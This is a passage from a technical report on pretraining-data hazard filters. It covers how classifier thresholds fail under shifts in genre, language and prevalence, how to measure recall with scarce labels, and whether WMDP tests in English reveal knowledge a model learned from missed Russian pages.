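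ChatGPT's edits helped nearly as much as human ones, while those by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 helped little, mainly because automatic edits often failed to reverse the label. Polyjuice changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is just as sexist, but the researchers' procedure would have labelled it harmless. They conclude that people need to check the labels of automatic edits. In a hazard sample, the same mistake would put a usable dangerous method into the training data labelled as harmless.

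HaloGuard applies the idea to prompts on a much larger scale. For every harmful subcategory in its written policy, the company created a harmless counterpart in which the user has a different purpose. The source data contains 155,769 harmless counterparts. Each takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensic work, and refers to four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or events. A check using web searches found errors in about 3% of these references.

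The report credits the pairs with much of the classifier's ability to tell harmful prompts from similar harmless ones, but includes no test of a classifier trained without them. The counterparts could also create a new shortcut. If harmless prompts mention statutes and agencies far more often than harmful ones, a classifier can learn to treat such references as a sign of safety.

Two documents that differ only in their stated purpose would not be a suitable pair for a document filter, because a dangerous protocol is just as dangerous under a heading about vaccine research. A suitable pair might be a paper with a usable method and a safety review that names the same organism, equipment and techniques without explaining how to use them.

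Such pairs can work alongside a consistency loss, provided the developer keeps faithful rewrites apart from summaries that drop the hazardous detail. If such a summary is treated as a faithful rewrite, the consistency loss will pull its score towards that of the dangerous original, while the pairs teach the student to separate the two. A hazard classifier should keep its decision when only the wording changes, and change it when the dangerous detail is gone. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) suggests a way to test for both. Its tests of classifiers trained on label-reversing pairs also include automatic edits that leave the label unchanged.

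## Thresholds that do not carry over

On a new genre or language, all of a student's scores may move up or down together. Hazardous documents then still score higher than harmless ones, but at the old threshold the filter removes far too many documents or hardly any. A threshold can also fail when the student is as accurate as before, because the new collection has longer documents or fewer hazardous ones.

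### Ranking and calibration

A student is calibrated on a collection if its scores match the real frequency of hazard. Of the documents that score about 0.2, for example, one in five should be hazardous. In symbols,

P(y = 1 | s(x) = s) = s, for every score s

A student can rank documents well without being calibrated. AUC, a measure of ranking, depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave AUC unchanged, but no document would then reach a threshold of 0.5.

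Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a case of this in a Polish classifier of harmful text. Most of its training texts were statements, while most of the 520 test prompts were instructions to a chatbot, such as "Write how...". The table shows an early version of the classifier.

| Category | AUC, test prompts | Average score of harmful examples, validation texts | Average score of harmful examples, test prompts |
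|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sexual content | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Hate | 0.86 | not reported | 0.55 |
| Crime | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

The ranking was still good for self-harm and sexual content, but the scores had collapsed. At a threshold of 0.5, F1 averaged 0.178 over these categories and a fifth, vulgarity, which had only four examples. Choosing the best threshold for each category on the test prompts themselves raised the average to 0.603. Crime is a partial exception because its ranking was also weak, as its lower AUC shows.

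Scores can also rise on unfamiliar material. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds so that seven image-and-text classifiers flagged at most 5% of harmless training examples. On average, they flagged 5% to 6% of harmless test examples from the same benchmark, but 17% to 20% of those from another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, uses "calibration transfer" to mean that a threshold keeps its false-positive rate on new harmless text.

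A threshold that works in one language may also fail in another. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. These sentences typically scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 42% of them in French and 58% in Portuguese. It also missed 54% of the sentences with implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. A new threshold would not have been enough to fix this, because AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

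### When hazardous documents become rarer

Suppose a student has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on two collections of a million documents each.

| Prevalence | Hazardous documents | Hazardous documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The filter removes about 10,000 harmless documents from each collection, along with nearly as many hazardous ones from the first but only 90 from the second. Getting precision back to 48% in the second collection would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, and a threshold high enough for that would usually lower recall.

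A change in prevalence also makes the scores themselves misleading. If the developer knows the new prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives a correction. Let π_s be the prevalence in the labelled sample and π_t the prevalence in the target text. The corrected score is

s_t(x) = s(x) · (π_t / π_s) / [s(x) · (π_t / π_s) + (1 − s(x)) · (1 − π_t) / (1 − π_s)]

This adds the same amount to every document's log-odds:

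ln(s_t / (1 − s_t)) = ln(s / (1 − s)) + ln(π_t / (1 − π_t)) − ln(π_s / (1 − π_s))

The training set of O'Brien and colleagues was 34% hazardous, but their teacher labelled only about 11% of the web pages it was given as hazardous. For web pages like these, correcting for the difference divides the odds of hazard by about four. A score of 0.5 would become 0.20, and a score at their threshold of 0.0105 would become 0.003.

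The correction assumes pure label shift, in which P(X|Y) stays the same, as *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) states. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives the same formula, but its derivation assumes instead that P(Y|X) stays the same, which would leave nothing to correct.

Pure label shift is unlikely when the genre or language changes too. Most of the hazardous documents in O'Brien and colleagues' training set were papers and rewrites, which do not read like hazardous web pages, so the corrected scores above are only illustrative. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) reports nearly perfect calibration after a similar correction, but on simulated data designed to satisfy the label shift assumption.

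The student must also be calibrated on its sample before the correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the correction does not change the size of an error in log-odds. If a student's log-odds are two units too high on forum posts, they will still be two units too high afterwards.

Finally, the developer rarely knows the new prevalence, π. In principle, the developer can estimate it from the share of flagged documents, q = rπ + f(1 − π), where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. But at low prevalence, a small error in f causes a large error in the estimate. If the true prevalence is 0.01% and the developer takes f to be 1% when it is really 1.1%, the estimate is 0.12%, twelve times the true value.

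### Long documents

O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged a long document if any of its chunks exceeded the threshold, so it could catch a dangerous passage that made up only a small part of the document. If one chunk out of twenty scored 0.9 and the others scored 0.001, a filter that averaged the scores would get 0.046 and miss the document at a threshold of 0.5.

The cost is a false-positive rate that grows with length. If the student wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the rate for a harmless document with n chunks is

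document false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.5% and 20 chunks, this is about 9.5%. The table uses the same 0.5% for documents of typical lengths, with ModernBERT's limit of 8,192 tokens and with the 512-token limit of older encoders.

| Document | Tokens | Chunks of 8,192 | False-positive rate | Chunks of 512 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 1,220 | 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 1.5% |
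| Full research paper | 10,000 | 2 | 1.0% | 20 | 9.5% |
| Patent | 12,000 | 2 | 1.0% | 24 | 11.3% |
| Book | 100,000 | 13 | 6.3% | 196 | 62.6% |

Errors within one document are rarely independent. A student that wrongly flags one chunk of a harmless virology paper will probably flag others, so the real false-positive rate for a 20-chunk document should lie between 0.5% and 9.5%. The rate per chunk may also change with chunk size. Even so, a threshold that works on web pages can remove a large share of harmless books.

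The developer could raise the threshold for longer documents. Keeping the false-alarm rate for a 20-chunk document at 0.5% would require a rate of about 0.025% per chunk, and the higher threshold would make a single dangerous passage in a long document easier to miss. The developer could instead remove only the flagged chunks. A false alarm would then remove one chapter rather than a whole book, but the remaining text might still contain part of a dangerous method.

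### Removing a fixed share

The only basis O'Brien and colleagues give for their threshold of 0.0105 is that it removed about 5% of the mixed data for the last stage of training. They say they kept such tuning to a minimum to avoid overfitting.

Choosing a threshold by the share of documents it removes controls how much text the developer loses, in this case about 4.4 million documents. It does not show how many of those documents were hazardous or how many hazardous ones remain. If 1% of the collection were hazardous (an invented rate), precision would be at most about 20%, and recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

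The threshold also has no clear meaning as a trade-off. If the scores were calibrated on this collection, a threshold of 0.0105 would imply that the developers were willing to lose about 94 harmless documents to remove one hazardous one. Without labels from the collection, the actual trade-off is unknown.

The same threshold can remove different shares of two collections. At a threshold of 0.5, O'Brien and colleagues' student removed 0.94% of the pretraining corpus and 2.02% of the mixed collection. The keyword list had flagged similar shares of both (8.42% and 9.36%), so the student removed about 11% of the flagged documents in the first and 22% in the second. The 11% is close to the share the teacher had labeled hazardous in its sample of flagged web pages. The 22% may be higher because the mixed collection had a larger share of hazardous documents, or because the student gave scientific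 papers higher scores.

A developer can also fix the share separately for each language, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues did when they removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. This rule uses only the ranking, so it still works when a language raises or lowers every score by the same amount. But it ignores differences in prevalence. If a filter removes a share k of the documents, then

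recall ≤ k / π and precision ≤ π / k

If two languages have a million documents each, removing the top-ranked 5% removes 50,000 documents from each. If 10% of the documents in the first language are hazardous, it has 100,000 hazardous documents, so even a perfect ranking gives a recall of only 50%. If 0.01% are hazardous in the second language, it has only 100, so at least 49,900 of the removed documents are harmless.

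Fixed-share removal is more useful when hazardous documents are very rare in every language. Nearly all documents are then harmless, so the developer knows without labels that removing the highest-scoring 1% in each language gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. The developer can choose the share for each language based on how much harmless text can be lost, but recall is still unknown.

### Separate thresholds for sources and languages

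With some labelled documents from each source or language, the developer can set a separate threshold for each at a chosen error rate. Harmless examples alone are enough to control the false-positive rate. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested this on classifiers that judge an image together with a request. Thresholds carried over from one dataset to another were unreliable. With thresholds reset so that about 5% of the harmless examples from the target dataset scored above them, the classifiers met the study's criterion in all 16 set-ups for each of two models.

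Even after the reset, average recall was only 13% for one model and 7% for the other. This was about 97% of the recall that the best possible threshold could achieve at that false-positive rate, so a better threshold would have helped little. Resetting a hazard filter's threshold this way would protect harmless text from a new source but might leave most of the hazardous text in the corpus.

The confidence threshold that keeps a system's errors within 5% can differ widely between languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), it was 0.52 for English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages.

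Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, compared a single threshold for African languages with a separate one for each language. Their classifier sorts news articles by topic. For each article, the system lists every topic that scores above the threshold, applies the topic if there is only one, and otherwise passes the article to a person. The threshold is meant to put the right topic on the list for 90% of articles. A single threshold set on all languages together met this target on average, but the right topic was on the list for only 77.5% of Somali articles. Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%.

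The improvement came with a rise in the share of Somali articles sent to a person, from 9.5% to 42.9%. Most hazard filters have no one to read uncertain cases, so the developer would have to keep or remove nearly half the text in a language like Somali unchecked.

A separate threshold also cannot help a classifier that does not work in the language. Vangala and Navya tested a second classifier, which labels the sentiment of tweets, on Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages absent from its training data. With the common threshold, the labels it applied without human review were right 34% to 38% of the time, about the same as guessing among three classes. With separate thresholds, it passed at least 95% of the tweets to a person. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, three much larger safety classifiers had an AUC of 0.54 on Hindi in Latin letters, so no threshold would have reliably separated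 hateful sentences from harmless ones.

Some developers rely on a wide safety margin instead of new labels. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, moved thresholds between datasets and found that the share of failures stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases, because the original thresholds were very cautious. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), however, a threshold carried over from one set of exam questions to another was so strict that two of the models answered none of the new questions. Similarly, a hazard filter with a very low threshold protects recall but may remove most of an unfamiliar genre.

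### Recalibrating on a few target labels

Recalibration passes the scores through a curve fitted to labelled examples. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) explains that temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by a single positive number. The prevalence correction can only add a fixed amount to the log-odds. These methods can also correct scores that are too extreme or too close together, and they do not assume that the texts within each class stay the same.

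Recalibrating a classifier for new text requires labels from that text. When Górski and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to their original validation texts, F1 on the new prompts rose only from 0.178 to about 0.22. With a later version of the classifier, they fitted thresholds on 172 of the new prompts and tested on the other 348. F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.603, and to 0.699 when they also fitted a temperature for each category. The last figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.493 to 0.797.

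They credit temperature scaling with the second gain, but it cannot change the order of the scores, so better thresholds would have produced the same decisions. All the thresholds they publish are multiples of 0.025, which suggests that they searched only those values. Temperature scaling probably helped by making finer or lower thresholds available. In a direct check of whether recalibration itself changes decisions, *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* recalibrated the scores and moved the thresholds to match, and none of 127,428 decisions changed.

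The 172 prompts also had a serious flaw as calibration data. About 97% of the full set concerned crime and almost none were safe, so flagging everything gave the best F1. For crime, the fitted temperature was 4.3 and the fitted threshold was 0.025, equivalent to a threshold of about one in seven million on the original scores. With these values, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. After Górski and colleagues refitted the temperature and threshold on a set that was 39% safe text, the classifier flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but F1 on the new prompts fell to 0.496, about the same as it had been at a threshold of 0.5.

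Developers of hazard filters usually have plenty of harmless documents from a new source but hardly any hazardous ones. They may be able to borrow examples from a related language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) trained safety classifiers on widely used languages plus a few examples from one less common language. With the language model Gemma, average F1 was 0.912 in that language and 0.908 in other less common ones. With Llama, it was 0.804 and 0.628, so borrowed examples do not always help.

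A developer can also add hazardous examples to the calibration set. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which screens orders for synthetic DNA, used 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins, although far fewer than 1% of real orders are hazardous. A sample with the real proportions would have contained too few hazards to set a threshold. If the added examples are typical of the hazardous text in the new source, the developer can use them to estimate a threshold's recall, but the precision measured on such a set will be far higher than in real use.

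## Measuring robustness when labels are scarce

To find out whether a student works on Russian pages or forum posts, a developer must test it on hazardous examples of each. Such documents are hard to find, so they may pool everything into one test set and report a single score, which does not show how well the student does on each kind.

### A good average and a bad group

Here are invented results for a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents.

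| Group | Hazardous | Flagged | Recall | Harmless | Flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English papers | 800 | 760 | 95% | 500 | 25 | 0.96 |
| English web pages | 150 | 135 | 90% | 400 | 12 | 0.91 |
| Forum posts | 30 | 12 | 40% | 60 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Russian pages | 20 | 2 | 10% | 40 | 0 | 0.18 |
| All | 1,000 | 909 | 91% | 1,000 | 40 | 0.93 |

The overall F1 of 0.93 is about as good as the published scores of hazard and medical filters, yet the student misses nine in ten hazardous Russian pages. Raising recall on Russian pages to 90% would increase the overall F1 only to 0.94.

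A small group of documents can still account for much of the hazardous text that the student misses. Suppose a corpus contains 9,500 hazardous documents in English, of which the student misses 5%, and 500 in Russian, of which it misses 90%. Filtering then leaves 475 hazardous documents in English and 450 in Russian. Russian documents made up 5% of the hazardous documents before filtering and make up nearly half of those that remain.

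Developers should report recall and the false-positive rate for each group, and choose the groups before they see any results. Language and source are natural ways to group documents, but combining them quickly increases the number of labels needed. Five sources in ten languages make 50 groups, each of which needs its own hazardous documents. Testing changes of wording requires less new labelling, because developers can rewrite documents that already have labels and measure the flip rate.

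### How many hazardous documents a test needs

If a student misses a share m of the hazardous documents in a group, the chance that it flags all n of the hazardous documents in a random test sample is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the student misses none of 60 hazardous documents, m is 4.9%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the student misses less than about 5% of the group's hazardous documents. The table shows how many random documents someone has to label, on average, to find enough hazardous ones.

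| Hazardous documents, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Random documents at 0.1% prevalence | Random documents at 0.01% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

If an expert needs two minutes per document, labelling 60,000 documents for one group takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and labelling ten groups would take about ten years.

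The 5% bound also requires the classifier to catch all 60 hazardous documents. A single miss raises the bound to 7.7%. With six misses, the estimated recall is 90%, but the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 96%. Each bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so with ten groups, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten 5% bounds at once, the developer needs about 100 hazardous documents per group, again with no misses.

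A teacher model can screen the test pages so that experts check only the ones it flags. The test then counts any hazardous page the teacher misses as harmless, so it measures recall only on hazards the teacher can recognise. If the student misses exactly the same hazardous Russian pages as the teacher, its measured recall will still be perfect.

False alarms are much easier to measure because harmless documents are plentiful. If the student flags none of 300 harmless patents, its false-positive rate on patents is probably below 1%.

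### Sampling by score

The developer can find more hazardous documents for the same effort by labelling a larger share of the documents with high scores. This distorts the sample, but weighting corrects the distortion. If document i had a probability p_i of entering the sample, it counts as 1/p_i documents:

estimated recall = Σ 1/p_i over flagged hazardous documents / Σ 1/p_i over all hazardous documents in the sample

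In an example with invented numbers, a group of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and the threshold is 0.0105.

| Score | Documents | Hazardous | Labelled | Hazardous documents found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 2,000 | 700 | 400 | 140 | 5 |
| 0.0105 to 0.5 | 18,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.001 to 0.0105 | 80,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Below 0.001 | 900,000 | 20 | 1,800 | 0.04 | 500 |

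The developer labels 6,000 documents and finds about 162 hazardous ones, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about six. The 160 hazardous documents that the classifier flagged represent 140 × 5 + 20 × 10 = 900 hazardous documents, and the two it missed represent 80. The estimated recall is 900/980, or 92%, close to the true 90%.

The estimate is weakest in the bottom row, which covers documents scoring below 0.001. About 96% of such samples will contain no hazardous document from this band, so the estimated number there will be zero. But finding none among 1,800 documents is compatible with a rate of up to 0.17%, or about 1,500 hazardous documents in the band, and recall could then be as low as 36%. In the other 4% of samples, one hazardous document appears and counts as 500, which lowers the estimated recall to about 61%.

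More labels from the bottom band would help. If the developer labelled 27,000 documents there and found no hazards, at most about 100 hazardous documents could plausibly remain in the band, and recall would be at least about 83%, setting aside uncertainty in the other bands. The total would be roughly 31,000 labels, still about half as many as it would take to find 60 hazardous documents by random sampling.

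Errors in this field also tend to collect in the bottom band. A student that gives low scores to everything in Russian puts the hazardous Russian pages there too. Sampling each language separately prevents English pages from crowding them out, but the developer still needs a second signal to choose which low-scoring pages to read. That signal could be another model's scores or search terms chosen by a Russian-speaking expert, though hazards that both signals miss will still go uncounted.

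A keyword gate makes the problem worse because the student never scores the documents that the gate doesn't flag. If a developer read 10,000 of the 375 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues' list left unflagged and found no hazards, the rest could still contain up to about 112,000 hazardous documents.

### Anthropic's test on synthetic documents

Some developers have a model write hazardous documents instead of searching for real ones. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this because they had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers of text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless examples by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. A version of the same model that had not been trained to refuse produced the hazardous examples by answering questions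 from WMDP.

They describe six methods under five headings:

- **Fine-tuned classifier:** a small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text.
- **Prompted classifier:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy on what to flag. A second version of the policy focused on another aspect of the subject.
- **Holdout loss:** a comparison between an ordinary language model and one specialised in harmful text, either by fine-tuning or by examples in its prompt. If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document is probably harmful.
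- **FastText:** a very cheap classifier that uses words and pairs of words.
- **Named entities:** a list of names linked to such weapons. A document's score is the density of these names in its text.

The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned one at 0.94. The researchers did not calculate an F1 for the list of names because the list was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

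They then ran a harder test of the classifiers. They pretrained models from scratch on equal numbers of filtered or unfiltered documents and evaluated them on multiple-choice questions from WMDP. They compared three filters: the fine-tuned classifier alone, the same classifier run in parallel with the list of names, and a two-step filter that added the prompted classifier. Adding the list did not consistently improve the results. The two-step filter failed altogether, as the model trained on its output did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered text.

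This surprised the researchers, since the prompted classifier had performed best on synthetic documents. They suggest two explanations but tested neither. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, which would be distribution shift. Harm may also be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn the finer distinctions from labelled examples.

Distribution shift is a plausible cause, because versions of a single model wrote all the test documents as answers to exam questions, and the set included no patents, forum threads or badly scanned papers. The prompted classifier was also judging text that it, or a close variant of it, had written. The filter's design may also have contributed. If the second step reviewed only documents that the first had flagged, it could return hazardous documents to the corpus but could not remove more. That would weaken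 the filter but would not explain why the score rose above the unfiltered model's, though a slight rise could be chance.

The researchers also read some of the flagged documents and found the kind of information they wanted to remove. This supports the filter's precision but gives no evidence about its recall, because nobody read the unflagged documents to see what the filter had missed.

They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, it lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Measured from the level of guessing, the reduction is

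(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points. If this is a standard error, the true reduction probably lies between 22% and 44%. At this threshold, the researchers found no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science.

Filtering with a classifier that had an F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by about a third. The remaining two thirds may come from documents the filter missed or from harmless science that helps answer the same questions.

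### Training a model as the final test

The most relevant test of a filter is to train a model on the filtered text and test which questions it can answer. This accounts for the effect of each error, whereas recall counts all missed pages equally. A missed page may change nothing if it repeats a textbook, but may matter a great deal if it contains the only clear description of a method.

The test is expensive. One training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and a $476,000 computing contract covered their pretraining runs. A developer can afford to run the test for a few filters, but not for every threshold and group.

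O'Brien and colleagues tested each model on two sets of questions drawn from WMDP's biology section. The first set has 868 ordinary multiple-choice questions, which remained after the researchers removed 405 that three language models could answer from the options alone. For the 1,076 questions in the second set, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, without showing it the options together. Guessing gives 25% on both sets.

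| Filter in the first stage | Filter in the last stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| List only | List only | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| List only | List and student | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| List and student | List and student | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| List and student | List only | 36.8% | 25.2% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, every filtered model was within 2 points of guessing, a difference that chance could produce with 1,076 questions. On multiple choice, the filtered models stayed 9 to 12 points above guessing, which may come partly from real knowledge and partly from exploiting clues in the options. In the full WMDP biology test, the longest answer is correct 46% of the time, and subtler clues may remain after the removal of the 405 questions.

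The researchers also checked whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered models arose only because the filtered models were less familiar with the test format. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points on the biology questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the training data, but argue that the near-random scores suggest sufficiently high recall. This is reasonable for the knowledge the questions cover, but it does not establish what the recall was. A filter with 99% recall would lead to a score near 25%, and so might one with 90% recall if it left too little relevant text for a model of this size to learn from.

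The questions also favour the filter. They draw on the same collection of papers as most of the student's hazardous training documents, so they test the knowledge that the filter was most likely to catch.

The test takes less compute with smaller models, but they may have learned too little to answer questions. Rathi and Radford had this problem with models below 1.8 billion parameters, so they measured how well those models predicted held-out medical text instead. A developer could do the same for each group, for example by comparing how well a model predicts hazardous and harmless Russian pages. The harmless pages are necessary because a model that has learned little Russian may predict both kinds badly.

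### How classifier errors reach the model

Rathi and Radford express the strength of a filter as a slowdown, which is how much less computation a model trained on unfiltered text would have needed to predict medical text as well as a model trained on filtered text. For their largest models, removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing single tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times.

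To see how errors affect this figure, they took the labels of their best token classifier, flipped some of them at random, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. If the classifier has accuracy a and they flip a share r of its labels, the new error rate is

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping one label in ten raised the classifier's error rate from 11% to about 19%. The slowdown fell most steeply at the lowest error rates and levelled off at higher ones.

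Simple proportions may explain part of this shape. A rise in a filter's miss rate from 1% to 2% doubles the hazardous text left in the corpus, while a rise from 20% to 21% adds only 5%. The last few points of recall would then matter most, and they are the hardest to measure with 60 hazardous documents.

*Beyond Data Filtering* shows the effect of misses without any false alarms. The researchers trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to keep it from learning Spanish, and varied the share of Spanish stories that the filter missed. Even a few missed stories made the model much better at predicting Spanish. But the corpus had 1.2 billion tokens, so if half were Spanish, missing 1% would leave 6 million Spanish tokens. A dangerous method that appears in a handful of papers gives a model far less text to learn from. The paper also proposes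 making missed text less harmful by training the model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a small set of its parameters, which the developer then deletes.

Random errors may be a poor model of domain or language shift. Randomly flipping the labels of single tokens leaves scattered fragments of medical text in the training data, while a student classifier that fails on Russian leaves complete Russian documents. A model can probably learn a procedure more easily from one complete document than from the same number of words scattered across a thousand documents.

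Rathi and Radford made up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing text. This works because some useful text remains, and a large enough model can still learn the useful subjects from it. However, it works only if the classifier still ranks most unwanted text above most useful text. If a student gives every Russian page a score between 0.005 and 0.008, lowering the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.005 removes every Russian page.

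In their experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as models grew. They warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. A good result on a small test model is therefore weaker evidence about a much larger one.

### Would English questions reveal what a model learned in Russian?

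WMDP's questions are in English. If a filter misses hazardous pages in Russian, WMDP will reveal this only if the model trained on the filtered data can use what it learned from Russian text to answer questions in English.

The most careful evidence concerns the opposite direction. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and continued its training on Persian, with some English mixed in. Before the Persian training, they used several methods to remove sentences about 500 facts, such as where a person died, from the Persian text. They then tested the model on these facts, with five possible answers to each. If the model could still recall a fact in Persian, it had probably learned it from English.

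| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | On facts the model knew in English | On facts it did not know in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |

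Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian. On facts the model knew in English, accuracy in Persian was 39.9% even though the Persian text never mentioned the subject, compared with 27.5% for the model without any Persian text. With the complete Persian text, accuracy rose to 59.7%. Transfer from English thus accounts for roughly two fifths of the gain, although each model knew a slightly different set of facts in English.

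Transfer depended heavily on how often English text mentioned the subject. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly transferred. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, accuracy in Persian was 46% to 51%.

Oji and colleagues found the least transfer when they removed an obscure person from the Persian text and the English text contained few mentions of that person. A filtered corpus with missed Russian pages is similar, because the filter has removed most of the English text on the hazardous subject and few Russian pages remain. If transfer works the same way in both directions, an English test will detect very little of what the model learned from those pages.

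Suppose a model has learned the answers to a fifth of the questions on a four-option test from Russian pages that the classifier missed, and guesses the rest. It would score 40% in Russian. If two fifths of that knowledge carried over to English, it would score 31% in English, and a developer would notice. If a tenth carried over, it would score 26.5%, which is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to tell apart on a test of about 1,000 questions.

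Transfer may be greater in practice. Oji and colleagues suggest that it may have been limited because Persian and English share no script, so hazardous pages in French or German, or papers that give technical names in Latin letters, might influence English answers more. The model was also small, at 572 million parameters, and a larger one might transfer more. However, they cite *ECLeKTic* by Goldman and colleagues (2025), which found that larger models recall more facts overall but are not much better at carrying them from one language to another.

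*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) studies transfer from other languages into English and describes the transfer of facts in large language models as underexplored. No one appears to have published a similar study for hazardous knowledge.

Poor transfer would not make the missed pages safe, because a user could ask the question in Russian and have the answer translated. The developer therefore needs to test the model in every language in which the filter may have missed documents, and to ask an unfiltered model the same questions. If the unfiltered model also scores 25% in Russian, the filtered model's 25% shows only that the test is too hard for both. Some questions should come from Russian sources, since translations of WMDP cover only the topics in the English original. Native speakers should write these questions, because machine translation can introduce errors of grammar and meaning.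 Oji and colleagues had their Persian test sentences written from scratch for this reason.

In the sentence-removal experiment, accuracy was 40.0% after removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer, and 32.4% after removing every mention of the subject. Oji and colleagues think the model pieced the facts together from neighbouring sentences. A hazard filter that removes only the flagged chunks of a document may similarly leave hazardous knowledge in the remaining text.

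A developer could measure transfer into English by using a harmless subject, such as medicine, in place of a hazardous one. The developer would train one model on a corpus with medical text in Russian but none in English, and another on a corpus with no medical text in either language. Comparing the two models' answers to medical questions in both languages would show how much the first model had learned from the Russian text, and how much of that an English test would miss.
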